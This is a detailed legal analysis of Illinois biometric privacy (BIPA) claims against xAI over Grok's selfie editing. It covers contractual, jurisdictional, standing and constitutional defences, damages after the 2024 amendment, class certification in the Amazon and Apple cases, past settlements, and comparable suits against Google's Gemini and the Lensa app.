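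A valid arbitration clause would help xAI more than the class waiver alone. In 2006 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to enforce a class waiver in a mobile phone contract, because a customer with a $150 claim would have spent more than that to pursue it. BIPA claims are worth more, so the same argument is weaker for Wilson. If the arbitration clause is valid, he could hardly make the argument at all, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against class waivers in arbitration clauses.

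Arbitration can also be expensive for companies, because lawyers can file thousands of individual demands at once. About 35,000 people filed demands against Samsung over the same photo software that later led to the Seventh Circuit's ruling on control. The American Arbitration Association, which xAI's terms also name, billed Samsung about $4 million in initial fees. Samsung refused to pay, and in 2024 the Seventh Circuit held that the trial judge could not force it to.

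### Texas law and Hartman v. Meta

Moving Wilson's case to Texas could change which state's law applies, though it would not automatically end his BIPA claim. Federal courts normally follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that when a valid forum clause sends a case elsewhere, the receiving court uses its own state's choice-of-law rules. A judge in Fort Worth would therefore use Texas rules to decide whether the clause selecting Texas law displaces BIPA.

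A judge in northern Texas has already enforced such a clause against a BIPA claim. In *Baker v. Match Group* (2024), a suit against the company that owns Tinder, he accepted that Illinois had a greater interest in the case than Texas but found no conflict with Illinois policy serious enough to override the contract. Texas has its own biometric privacy law, which is not limited to Texans, and he thought the Texas attorney general would have reason to act for everyone affected.

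The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois reached the opposite result on 20 February 2026, in *Hartman v. Meta*. The plaintiffs allege that Meta scanned their faces when they used filters in its Messenger apps, which, according to Cities 92.9, could make a user look like a cartoon kitten or unicorn. For this motion, the parties agreed that the adults had clicked a sign-up button below a link to Meta's terms, which specified California law. Meta argued that the choice of California law ended the BIPA claims.

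Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held that she could disregard the clause only if California law would violate a fundamental policy of Illinois and Illinois had a materially greater interest in the case. She found that both conditions were met. California's privacy statute covers only California residents and lets them sue only over data breaches, so applying it would have left the plaintiffs with no equivalent right. She gave little weight to Meta's California headquarters, reasoning that a state's interest in protecting its residents usually outweighs another state's interest in a company based there.

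Meta's most substantial argument was that if people can waive their BIPA rights by contract, they can also waive them by agreeing to another state's law. It relied on a 1996 Seventh Circuit decision. Rosenstengel took no position on whether people can waive BIPA rights. She followed later decisions that require a court to consider Illinois policy first, and noted that users could not negotiate Meta's terms.

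Rosenstengel's ruling helps Illinois users even if they clearly accepted xAI's terms. But it does not bind other judges, and Texas law is closer to BIPA than California law is. Two rulings she cited from the federal court in northern Illinois may be a better comparison. The judges in those cases refused to apply Washington law, although Washington has its own biometric statute. As in Texas, the attorney general enforces that statute, and Illinois users would have lost their right to sue if Washington law had applied.

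An Illinois judge would therefore probably apply BIPA, while a judge in northern Texas might well not, so the argument over faint grey text matters much more than it seems to. Wilson could also oppose a transfer by arguing that he would lose his BIPA rights, but federal courts enforce valid forum clauses in all but exceptional cases. He would have a stronger argument if he could show that he never agreed to the clause.

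### Conduct outside Illinois

Illinois statutes don't normally apply to events outside the state. In a 2005 consumer fraud case against State Farm, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the relevant events must occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. BIPA's text does not extend the law beyond that limit.

xAI has the facts for a serious argument here. The company has its main office in Austin, its best-known data centres are around Memphis, Tennessee, and its engineers presumably designed Grok outside Illinois. If the breach is the scan itself, it happened wherever the servers are, and the only event in Illinois was a user pressing a button. In 2021 a federal judge in Delaware dismissed a complaint by Illinois residents that Amazon's cloud business and another company had taken voiceprints from their phone calls. The residents had called from Illinois, but they had not alleged that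 the companies did anything there.

The reply is that BIPA regulates a company's dealings with a person, requiring it to notify them and get their consent before taking their data. Failing to do either affects the person where they are. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument based on server location and found it reasonable to infer that the legislature meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity took place elsewhere. Rosenstengel followed that reasoning in *Hartman* and thought it unimportant that the plaintiffs had sometimes used Meta's products while travelling.

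Judge Chang refused to dismiss *Rivera v. Google* on this ground in 2017, because Rivera alleged that the photos came from a phone in Illinois. He put off a final answer until there was evidence of where the scanning took place. In 2022 a federal judge in Washington state ruled for Amazon and Microsoft on such evidence, in suits over photos that IBM had compiled for research. The judge found that neither company had done enough in Illinois for the state's law to apply, because their researchers had downloaded the photos in other states and the people pictured had never sent the companies anything.

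A selfie uploaded to Grok has a closer connection to Illinois, because it goes straight from the user's phone to xAI. A plaintiff still has to plead that connection. The *Class Action Complaint* against Fireflies.AI alleges that Katelin Cruz lived in Illinois and was there during the recorded meeting, which an Illinois organisation hosted from within the state. Wilson lives in Illinois, but he should also allege that he was there when he uploaded the photos.

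### Personal jurisdiction

Even if BIPA applies, an Illinois court needs authority over xAI. According to the October terms, xAI is a Nevada company based in Texas, so Illinois courts can't hear every kind of claim against it. Wilson has to show that xAI deliberately did business in Illinois and that his claim relates to that business.

xAI could answer that it offers Grok everywhere and did not aim it at Illinois. This defence worked for the Canadian maker of an app that turned selfies into cartoons. In 2022 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a BIPA suit against that company, even though people in Illinois had downloaded the app.

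But xAI also sells subscriptions, presumably to some customers in Illinois. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit allowed an Illinois court to hear a case against an out-of-state seller of dietary supplements that had taken online orders from Illinois and shipped the products there. A SuperGrok subscriber could rely on that decision more easily than someone who used Grok for free. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit went further and let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in his home state over data it allegedly took from his phone during a purchase, but that ruling does not bind Illinois courts.

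A win for xAI on this point would not decide whether it broke the law. The plaintiff could sue again in Texas or Nevada, but he would have to argue again there that BIPA applies. xAI must raise the defence at the start of the case or lose it.

### The injury that federal courts require

A federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Grok users may seem to have suffered none, because they asked for a picture and received one, and the reported allegations do not include a leak or identity theft. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that thousands of people could not sue a credit bureau that had wrongly marked them as possible terrorists, because it had never sent their files to anyone.

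The Seventh Circuit has nonetheless accepted that the main BIPA claim involves a real injury. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), Christine Bryant had willingly registered her fingerprint to buy food from a vending machine at work. The court held that a company that takes biometric data without the required notice and release denies the person the chance to make an informed choice, and that this harm was enough for a claim under section 15(b). The court found no such injury in Compass's alleged failure to publish a retention policy under section 15(a), because the company owed that duty to the public at large. Later that year the court allowed a different section 15(a) claim by a worker who alleged that her former employer had unlawfully kept her handprint data.

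Padilla's reported complaint about missing written consent fits *Bryant* well. It should not matter that he wanted the headshot, because Bryant also wanted the snack she was buying. His allegation about retention is closer to the handprint case. xAI could argue that the Supreme Court's 2021 decision undermines *Bryant*, but a federal trial judge in Illinois would have to follow the Seventh Circuit until that court or the Supreme Court ruled otherwise.

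Defendants have sometimes won other cases on the question of injury. Biometric Update's *Facebook celebrates an easy BIPA win; two other cases get jostled* reported in 2022 that Facebook had defeated a proposed class action because the plaintiff could not show that its biometric practices had harmed him.

xAI might not want such a victory in Illinois. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), it was the defendant that wanted to be in federal court. Melissa Thornley had sued Clearview in state court under the ban on profiting from biometric data, and she proposed a class of people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview removed the case, but the Seventh Circuit held that so narrow a claim gave her no standing and sent it back. Illinois state courts do not require any further injury. If Wilson lacked standing in federal court, he could probably continue in state court.

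### Free speech

The First Amendment protects gathering and using information as well as speech itself. Clearview relied on this when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it in Cook County. The company argued that BIPA unlawfully restricted it from analysing public photographs and giving its customers information about them.

In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson agreed that making faceprints for this purpose deserved some protection, but she refused to dismiss *ACLU v. Clearview*. She found that BIPA applies to faceprints whatever message a company wants to express, so she used a less demanding test than the one for censorship of particular views. The law passed that test because it served an important privacy interest and did not restrict more speech than necessary. Companies could still make faceprints with consent. A federal judge in Chicago rejected the same defence in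 other suits against Clearview in 2022.

xAI could make a better free speech argument than Clearview. Grok helps people make pictures, which are a traditional form of expression, while Clearview helps its customers find out who someone is. A rule that stopped people from editing photographs would be a much more direct burden on expression than a rule about searching a database.

For a selfie, however, the burden is small, because the user is already at the screen and xAI could ask for a written release before making the edit. BIPA does not limit what the finished picture may show. The privacy interest is also stronger than in Clearview's case if the selfie was never public. xAI's argument is stronger when the photo shows several people, because having to get a written release from each of them could in practice prevent someone from editing a picture of a crowd. A judge could therefore uphold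 the rule for selfies but doubt that it is valid for crowds.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is best known for protecting social networks from liability for users' posts. xAI could argue that a selfie is information the user provided, and that receiving, storing and altering it at the user's request are ordinary publishing functions.

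But BIPA claims do not depend on publication. The plaintiffs object to what xAI allegedly did with the photo, and the duty to obtain a release would apply even if nobody else saw the result. If Grok did compute a faceprint, that information came from xAI's software rather than from the user. In 2020, a Vermont judge rejected Clearview's Section 230 defence after the state sued the company for collecting photographs and using them for facial recognition. She found that the case was about Clearview's own conduct rather than the content of the photos.

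Another part of Section 230 protects services that block obscene or otherwise objectionable material in good faith. It could become relevant if discovery showed that xAI scans faces only to prevent abusive edits, because xAI would then have a sympathetic argument that Illinois was punishing it for a safety measure. But the plaintiffs would be suing over missing consent, not blocked pictures, and xAI could run the same check after asking for a release.

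## What the claim could be worth and who could share in it

If an Illinois user overcomes those defences and proves a breach, xAI could owe that user $1,000 if the breach was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. The total depends on how many people the court includes in the class and whether each can recover once or several times. In the big face-scanning cases so far, companies have settled for far less than the law allows.

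### What a winning plaintiff can recover

Section 20 of BIPA (*740 ILCS 14/20*) allows a person to recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. The winner can also recover reasonable legal fees, including expert witness costs. The court can issue an injunction, which could require xAI to change how Grok handles photos.

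BIPA sets no fixed sum for violations by a company that took reasonable care. xAI could argue that it reasonably believed BIPA did not apply, because the law on general AI models is still unsettled. Plaintiffs could answer that any company handling pictures of faces knew about BIPA by 2024, after the Facebook and Google settlements. Their argument for recklessness would be stronger for uploads made after Padilla sued, because xAI knew of the specific allegation by then.

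A plaintiff may not have to show the company's state of mind at the start of the case. In the case against Onfido, an identity-checking company, a federal judge treated negligence and recklessness as relevant to relief rather than as elements of the claim, according to Biometric Update's *Settlements mount in Illinois face biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

An injunction could cost an AI company more than the damages. Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators have asked a court to make Meta destroy or retrain voice models that they say contain their voiceprints (Loevy & Loevy, *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). A Grok user could ask for a similar order if discovery showed that xAI had trained its models on face scans.

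#### No proof of loss

BIPA lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue. In the thumbprint case, *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, Six Flags argued that this meant someone who had suffered an actual injury. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, holding that a person is aggrieved when a company violates their rights under the Act. It reasoned that the prospect of substantial liability gives companies a strong incentive to comply before anything goes wrong.

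#### Five years to sue

The five-year deadline for suing under BIPA comes from *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023), a case about a trucking company's fingerprint time clock. An appeals court had allowed only one year for claims under some parts of the law, but the Illinois Supreme Court applied five years to the whole law.

X's paying users could first upload images to Grok on 28 October 2024, according to EM360Tech (2024), so their claims could not expire under the five-year rule before late October 2029. If the two-year deadline in xAI's terms is valid, a suit filed in November 2026 would exclude only uploads from the feature's first few weeks, which would not greatly shrink the class.

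### One recovery per person

Until 2024, companies also risked having to pay for every scan. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs. White Castle argued that any breach had happened only at the first scan, so she had sued too late. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a new claim arises with every scan.

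White Castle estimated that damages for the whole class could exceed $17 billion, according to the law firm Smith Gambrell Russell (2026). The proposed class had at most about 9,500 current and former employees, so that came to roughly $1.8 million each. The court's majority acknowledged that the size of the potential damages was a problem, noted that trial judges could award less, and invited the legislature to clarify its intent.

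The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method more than once commits a single violation of the consent rule, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies when a company repeatedly discloses the same data to the same recipient.

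Grok's public image features came after the August 2024 amendment. A few people may have uploaded photos before then, because VentureBeat reported in April 2024 that xAI would "soon" offer an earlier image-reading model to testers and existing users. Editing came later still. The Decoder (2024) reported in December that X planned to add it soon for uploaded images. The dispute over whether the amendment applies to older cases therefore hardly affects Grok's users. The Seventh Circuit settled that dispute for federal courts in April 2026, holding that the amendment does apply.

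#### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 people in Illinois each uploaded ten selfies to Grok, and every upload led to a scan that breached the consent rule. These numbers are invented, since xAI has not published how many people in the state use the feature.

| How the court counts | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once per person | $100 million | $500 million |
| Once per person for each of two duties | $200 million | $1 billion |
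| Once per scan | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The amendment rules out the last row if all ten uploads involved the same identifier and the same method. It also makes the number of users matter much more than how often each used Grok, since a person who uploaded one selfie could recover as much as someone who uploaded a thousand.

#### Several duties, several recoveries

The middle row reflects a dispute that the amendment did not clearly resolve. The plaintiffs in *Marin* argue that each person can recover separately for each of the five duties in section 15 that the company breached. If the company breached all five, the hypothetical class could claim up to $500 million at the lower rate and $2.5 billion at the higher one.

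Lawyers who defend companies describe the limit in different ways. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, write that a plaintiff can recover at most $1,000 or $5,000 per person. Kogan and Eisen (2026), in *BIPA Game Changer*, describe the limit as one recovery per person "per violation type", which is closer to the *Marin* plaintiffs' position.

The statute's text partly supports the plaintiffs. The legislature set separate limits on recovery for the consent and disclosure rules, which suggests that a person could recover under both, and it set no limit for the other three duties. But a judge could decide that two awards for essentially one failure would be excessive.

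#### The same identifier and the same method

Plaintiffs could also try to recover more than once under the consent rule by arguing that Grok used several methods. One user might have asked Grok to describe a selfie in 2024, edited another with Aurora in 2025 and used Grok Imagine in 2026. If these tools process faces differently, that user could argue that the amendment allows a separate recovery for each.

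This argument seems weak for routine software updates, because it would make every new version of a model a new violation and bring back much of the liability the legislature wanted to remove. It is stronger if one tool makes a face template and another does not. Even then, the user would have to show that both tools scanned his face geometry.

The limit applies to each person, including other people in a user's photos. If a user uploads ten pictures of himself with the same friend, and Grok scans both faces each time, there are two potential recoveries under the consent rule, one for the user and one for the friend, and the user cannot collect the friend's.

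#### A judge can award less

A breach does not guarantee the full sum. Under Section 20, a winning party "may recover" damages, which *Cothron* treated as discretionary. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, the Seventh Circuit drew a similar conclusion in April 2026 from the words "at most". The court thought that even plaintiffs with thousands of scans might not be entitled to the full award.

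A month earlier, in an order in *Tanya Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026), the Seventh Circuit had amended an opinion to add a sentence on how a judge might set damages for a whole class, giving the example of a common amount per scan. A judge in a Grok case might combine this approach with the 2024 limit by awarding, say, $100 per upload, up to $1,000 per person. Under that formula, a person who tried the feature once would get $100.

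### Whether Grok's users can sue as one class

*Svoboda v. Amazon* is the best guide to whether a court would let Wilson or Padilla represent other users. Amazon's shopping app had a virtual try-on tool that showed lipstick or glasses on a customer's face. Two customers alleged that it captured their facial geometry without the notice and release that BIPA requires. A trial judge certified a class of everyone who had used the tool in Illinois since September 2016, an estimated 100,000 people or more. The Seventh Circuit upheld the certification in 2025, in an opinion by Judge Michael Scudder.

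Amazon had used two programs, its own and one from the company ModiFace, but they worked in similar ways. Every customer's claim raised the same questions: whether the data counted as biometric identifiers, whether Amazon had collected them, and whether it had given the required notice. Scudder found that these questions mattered more than individual ones, such as where a customer was when she used the tool.

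The plaintiffs proposed to prove location with billing addresses, internet (IP) addresses and sworn statements. By one estimate, IP addresses placed mobile devices in the right city, within 100 kilometres, only 54% of the time. Scudder still accepted the combination as workable because Amazon could challenge any individual's proof later.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but in March 2026 no judge requested a vote. The company then said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to Mealey's *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026).

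#### What could divide the class

Grok's users differ from one another more than Amazon's customers did. Everyone who used Amazon's try-on tool wanted to see a product on a face, whereas Grok users can upload any picture, whether of their own face, a receipt or a dog, and ask for almost anything.

If xAI processes every image the same way, the main question about its software has the same answer for every class member. If analysis and editing use different encoders, the judge could create a subclass for each feature. The judge could also set date limits if a newer model worked differently from an older one. These divisions are manageable as long as xAI's records show which system handled each request.

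The terms of service are a more serious difficulty. Scudder treated consent as a common question because every Amazon customer clicked the same "try on" button. Grok's users reached it through the website, the phone app or X, and saw different screens and versions of the terms. The class action waiver and arbitration clause may bind only some of them. A court could divide users by sign-up screen and date, but only if xAI kept copies of the screens and records of who saw them.

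If Wilson never agreed to arbitrate but most other users did, xAI could argue that his claim is not typical of theirs and that he therefore cannot lead the case. A class limited to people who saw the same screen as Wilson would avoid this problem, but it would be smaller.

Another difficulty is identifying whose face is in each picture. xAI could search its stored uploads with face detection software, but a judge might hesitate to order more face processing because that is what the suit is about. xAI may also be unable to search photos it has deleted. Class members could instead swear that they uploaded pictures of themselves, as Amazon's customers could swear that they were in Illinois.

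Friends and strangers in the photos would be much harder to include. xAI probably has no email address for them, and they may not know that anyone uploaded their picture. A lawyer might leave them out to improve the chance that a judge certifies the class, even though BIPA protects them.

The class could instead be defined as it was in the Facebook case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* approved a class of Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a face template after 7 June 2011. A similar definition for Grok would cover only people whose faces xAI had turned into templates. It would avoid the problem of dogs and receipts, but the class would be empty if xAI makes no templates.

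### The Apple Photos classes

On 5 June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, who had ruled against Meta in *Hartman* that February, certified a much larger class in a suit against Apple. Apple's Photos app sorts pictures by the people in them into an album called People. The plaintiffs allege that the app makes faceprints to do this without the notice and consent BIPA requires.

Mealey's *1 Class, 2 Subclasses Certified In Apple Biometric Data Class Action Case* (2026) reports that Rosenstengel approved one class and two subclasses. Their definitions appear in 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition*:

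- The main class covers Illinois citizens whose own Apple device put a photo of them in a People album at any time since 13 September 2016.
- One subclass covers those with an album tagged with their name or another identifier and an iCloud account enabled for photo storage. iCloud is Apple's online storage service.
- The other covers those with recent software, at least 10 gigabytes of iCloud storage and at least 5,000 photos and videos in their iCloud library, at any time since 25 March 2025.

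Each definition requires the device's owner to be the person in the picture, which excludes friends and strangers. Lawyers for Grok's users could do the same by limiting their class to account holders who uploaded pictures of their own faces.

Apple argued that the court would need to examine each user's albums, because Apple cannot learn anyone's full name from an album labelled "Mum". The plaintiffs answered in their *Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Class* (2024) that BIPA does not require a name on a faceprint, and that Apple knows its customers' names and email addresses anyway. Bilyk reports that Rosenstengel agreed she can decide for everyone at once whether Apple can identify users from faceprints, alone or together with account details.

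She also found that what each user knew about the app was irrelevant to damages, according to MLex's *In US privacy case over Apple Photo app, plaintiffs win class certification* (2026). This would help Grok's users answer the objection that some of them understood the software better than others. She approved the use of Apple's Illinois customer lists, iCloud records and sworn declarations in combination to identify class members. xAI may have poorer records, especially for people who used Grok without an account.

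#### The $32.5 billion figure

Many reports on the case put Apple's possible liability at $32.5 billion, but no court has awarded or endorsed that sum. Cult of Mac's *Apple Photos lawsuit over facial recognition data can move forward* explains that it comes from multiplying 6.5 million people by $5,000. The number of people is the plaintiffs' estimate, which Rosenstengel mentioned in her order, and is about half the population of Illinois. At $1,000 per person, the total would be $6.5 billion.

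The total would reach the higher figure only if all those people proved membership, Apple had acted intentionally or recklessly towards all of them, and the judge awarded the maximum. The plaintiffs have not yet proved any violation. When Rosenstengel certified the class, she had not yet ruled on either side's request for summary judgment.

Cult of Mac also writes that the two subclasses could add about 1 million and 2.6 million people. The subclasses should not increase the total, because everyone who fits their definitions already belongs to the main class.

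The Seventh Circuit's Samsung ruling on control, two months after the certification, makes $32.5 billion even less likely, because the main class includes people whose faceprints may never have left their own devices. The subclass with large iCloud libraries has a stronger case because its members allege that Apple stored faceprints on its own servers. If the subclass has 2.6 million members, as reported, its claims would total $2.6 billion at the lower rate and $13 billion at the higher one. Grok's users resemble this subclass more than the main class, because xAI processes their photos on its own computers.

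The Apple case also shows that a very large class can still be certified. In January 2026, Judge Michael Mullen of the state court in Cook County certified the Siri class, although evidence put the number of Illinois users at 2.6 to 3.9 million, according to Duane Morris.

### What companies have actually paid

Facebook's settlement over its Tag Suggestions feature is the largest in a BIPA case. The company first agreed to pay $550 million, and the parties raised it to $650 million after Judge Donato questioned whether that was enough. The class had about 6.9 million members, so the settlement was worth about $94 each. At $1,000 per person, Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion, more than ten times what it paid.

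The people who filed claims received much more than $94, because most class members did not file. In a typical settlement, the lawyers' fees and costs come out of the fund, and people with valid claims share the rest. Biometric Update reported that about 1.6 million people would each receive a cheque for $397. That would total about $635 million and leave too little for the lawyers' fees, so somewhat fewer people were probably paid.

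Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over a Google Photos tool that groups pictures by face. Lawyers estimated that each claimant would receive $200 to $400, but the cheques sent in 2023 were for about $95. Early estimates can be far too high if more people file claims than expected.

TikTok's $92 million settlement covered users nationwide and a subclass in Illinois. Because of BIPA, people in Illinois received a little over $160 each, compared with about $27 elsewhere. One class member, Dennis Litteken, objected that only 1.4% of the class had filed claims and that the lawyers wanted more than $30 million. He blamed the low response on the effort to notify people. Each payment would have been smaller if more people had filed claims.

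Instagram, which Meta also owns, settled for $68.5 million in 2023. Clearview AI did not have enough cash for a comparable payment, so it offered the class a 23% stake in the company. A federal judge in Chicago approved the deal in March 2025. The parties valued the stake at about $52 million, based on an estimated company value of $225 million. Class members would receive money only after an event such as a sale or stock market listing, or if their representative chose a share of revenue instead.

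The one BIPA class action that reached a verdict before these rulings also ended in a settlement far below the initial sum. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had recklessly or intentionally violated the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class. The judge awarded $228 million, or $5,000 per driver. He later threw out the award because damages under BIPA are discretionary and a jury should have set the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million, about $1,640 per driver before legal fees.

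At Facebook's rate of $94 per class member, the hypothetical Grok class of 100,000 people would settle for $9.4 million instead of the $100 million the statute allows. If lawyers took a third and 22% of the members filed claims, each claimant would get about $285. At BNSF's rate, the settlement would be about $164 million, but BNSF settled after losing at trial.

A settlement with xAI could easily be smaller than the Facebook rate suggests. Facebook openly used software to recognise people, while it is still unknown whether Grok makes a face template. The plaintiffs would have more bargaining power if discovery showed that xAI stored templates.

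### Deterrence and proportion

Defenders of BIPA's damages argue that nobody would enforce the law without them. A person who suspects that an app has scanned his face usually cannot prove it without engineers and lawyers. The plaintiffs in the Amazon case reported spending more than $100,000 on experts to find out how the software worked. Scudder noted that Amazon had faced no meaningful individual suits over the tool, and agreed that $1,000 or even $5,000 was too little to make one worthwhile.

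He also treated the fixed sums as the legislature's permissible judgment that misusing biometric data violates privacy and deserves compensation, and said that sanctions may deter others. This fits the reasoning in *Rosenbach*. If a company had to pay only after someone suffered identity theft, it could collect fingerprints or face templates for years without consent and owe nothing until they leaked.

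Some evidence suggests that the suits change what companies do. When Google settled, a spokesman said the company would ask Illinois users to opt in to face grouping and make the same change nationwide. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, though it was also facing pressure from regulators and the public.

Deterrence can also lead a company to withhold a feature altogether. The plaintiffs in *Marin* allege that Meta kept its voice translation tool for Reels, its short videos, out of Illinois and Texas because of those states' laws. Withholding an image editor from Illinois would protect residents' faces, but it would also deny a useful tool to people who would have signed a release.

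Critics argue that the sums have little to do with any harm. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a group that favours limits on litigation, called the law a "windfall" two months after *Cothron*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, urged the Seventh Circuit to apply the 2024 limit to pending cases. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate settlement demands.

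Bilyk adds that most BIPA suits have targeted Illinois employers of all sizes, often over time clocks, and that lawyers typically take about a third of a settlement. A small company that bought a fingerprint clock from a supplier may not have known about the law. It could face financial ruin over a missing form, even though its workers had lost nothing and knew they were scanning their fingers.

These objections were strongest when each scan could add $1,000 or $5,000 in damages. White Castle's potential liability of $1.8 million per worker is hard to defend as either compensation or deterrence. Since the amendment, a person can usually recover at most $5,000 under the consent rule, however often they used the product. The total can still be enormous for a service with millions of users, but it grows with the number of people whose rights the company violated rather than the number of scans.

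The two sides also disagree about what the harm is. If it is identity theft or financial loss, $100 million looks excessive for 100,000 Grok users who received the pictures they wanted. If it is losing the chance to decide whether a company may measure their faces, every user suffered it, and $1,000 is the legislature's estimate of its value. *Rosenbach* adopted the second view in deciding who can sue, but it did not require judges to award the full amount.

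The Constitution also limits damages that are wildly out of proportion to the offence, and Scudder confirmed that a trial judge can reduce a BIPA award for this reason. For Grok, how long xAI kept the data could matter a great deal. A judge might see little reason to award each person $1,000 for numbers that existed for two seconds during an edit. She would have a much better reason if xAI had stored searchable face templates for years or kept collecting them after users complained.

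## How similar suits against other AI products have fared

No court appears to have decided whether a generative AI product scans a person's face geometry, as BIPA uses the term, when it edits a photo that the person uploaded. The first answer may come from *Adams v. Google*, a suit over Google's Gemini chatbot that began months before the Grok cases. Older suits over apps that turn selfies into avatars ended without a court deciding the question. Plaintiffs who have sued AI companies over faces and voices they never submitted for editing have different problems of proof.

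### Adams v. Google

John Adams, an Illinois resident, uploaded a close-up photo of his face to Gemini in late 2025, according to Cities 92.9. He asked for a professional profile picture for sites like LinkedIn and told the chatbot to put him in a suit, tidy his hair and tone down the dark skin under his eyes. In one prompt he wrote, "I am not balding". Gemini generated many edited photos.

Adams alleges that Google scanned his face to make these edits without getting his written consent or properly explaining how it would collect, store, use and destroy the scans. He seeks $1,000 or $5,000 per violation for himself and for potentially thousands of other Illinois residents who have used Gemini since its public launch.

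Adams's lawyers, from the Chicago firm McGuire Law, filed the suit in the Circuit Court of Cook County. Law360's *Sunita Bali (Los Angeles, CA)*, a list of one lawyer's cases, shows it in the federal court for northern Illinois on 7 April 2026, so Google had presumably moved it there from state court by then. By late May it was before Judge Sunil Harjani, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies*. No ruling on Adams's claim was known as of early December.

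| | Adams | Padilla | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Gemini | Grok | Grok |
| Photos | Close-up of his own face | Selfies | Selfies |
| Requests | LinkedIn picture, suit, hair, skin under the eyes | Professional headshot and other images | Editing or analysis |
| What the company allegedly captured | Scans of the face in the photo | "Biometrics", including faceprints | Scans of facial geometry |
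| Consent | No written consent | No written consent | Details unconfirmed |
| Keeping the data | Google did not explain storage or destruction | xAI retains faceprints | Details unconfirmed |
| Court | Cook County, then federal court in northern Illinois | Probably federal court in Illinois | Unconfirmed |

All three men make the same basic argument, that uploading a photo does not mean agreeing to a face scan. Padilla asked for the same kind of picture as Adams. But Adams asked only for edits, so a ruling in his case might not settle the part of Wilson's claim about selfies uploaded for analysis.

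Padilla also appears to describe the technology in more detail. MediaPost reports that he alleges Grok captured his biometrics by automatically locating something in the selfies, apparently the face or its features. If he can support this allegation, it will bring Grok closer to dedicated face recognition software, which courts have already treated as covered. The reporting on Adams's complaint has no comparable detail, although the full complaint may.

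The two men also make different claims about what happened to the data afterwards. Padilla has to show that xAI kept faceprints, which only xAI's records can confirm. Adams can point to what Google told its users, which is much easier to check, but those statements would help him little if Google turned out to have no scans.

#### What the prompts show

Adams's prompts could be useful evidence because they required different amounts of analysis of his face. A model can add a suit with little analysis of anything above the collar, but it has to locate a man's eyes to lighten the skin under them and roughly locate his hairline to tidy his hair. None of these edits necessarily requires data that could distinguish him from other people.

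The remark about balding seems to correct an earlier picture that gave Adams too little hair. Google could cite such a mistake as a sign that Gemini made up a plausible head rather than working from a precise record of his. Adams could reply that he recognised himself in the rest of the picture.

#### Evidence and contract terms

Adams could cite some evidence that Grok's users lack. Google released its image model Nano Banana in August 2025, so that model or a successor probably made his edits. Nair, Pandit and Kerner published likeness scores for Nano Banana but did not test Grok.

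Google also runs Google Photos, which can group a user's pictures by face. If Adams had turned that feature on, Google might hold a face template of him to compare with whatever Gemini computed. A judge who asks what a company *could* do with its data might count that against Google. xAI has no known product like this.

Google's general terms of service choose California law and the courts of Santa Clara County but do not require arbitration. It is unclear whether Google has invoked them against Adams. If it did, the ruling in *Hartman v. Meta*, which also concerned a clause choosing California law, would help him more directly than it would help a Grok user facing xAI's Texas clause.

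#### What a ruling would mean for Grok

Harjani dismissed *Martell v. X Corp.* for lack of technical detail, so he will probably want facts about what Gemini computes. If he dismisses Adams's complaint only for lack of detail, Padilla and Wilson could try to supply more in theirs. A ruling that an image editor's embeddings cannot identify anyone would hurt them much more.

Harjani's ruling would not bind other trial judges, but it would give both Grok's users and xAI a federal opinion to cite on nearly the same facts, which neither side has now.

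The move to federal court could also split the case. If Adams's claim about data destruction is only that Google failed to publish a policy, that claim would probably have to return to Cook County under *Bryant v. Compass Group*.

### Lensa, Wombo and other selfie apps

The Lensa app became popular in late 2022 for its "magic avatars", stylised portraits made from ten to twenty selfies. Its maker, Prisma Labs, said it trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on each customer's photos and deleted that copy once the avatars were ready. Lensa's privacy policy referred to the position, orientation and topology of a user's face, which is much closer to BIPA's language than anything in xAI's terms.

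In *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, filed in federal court in San Francisco on 15 February 2023, Jack Flora and other Illinois users alleged that Lensa captured the facial geometry in their selfies without the notice and release that BIPA requires. Their technical argument was arguably better than the one about Grok, because a copy of a model fine-tuned to reproduce one customer's face contains lasting information about that person, while a general image editor may hold its embeddings only for the length of a request.

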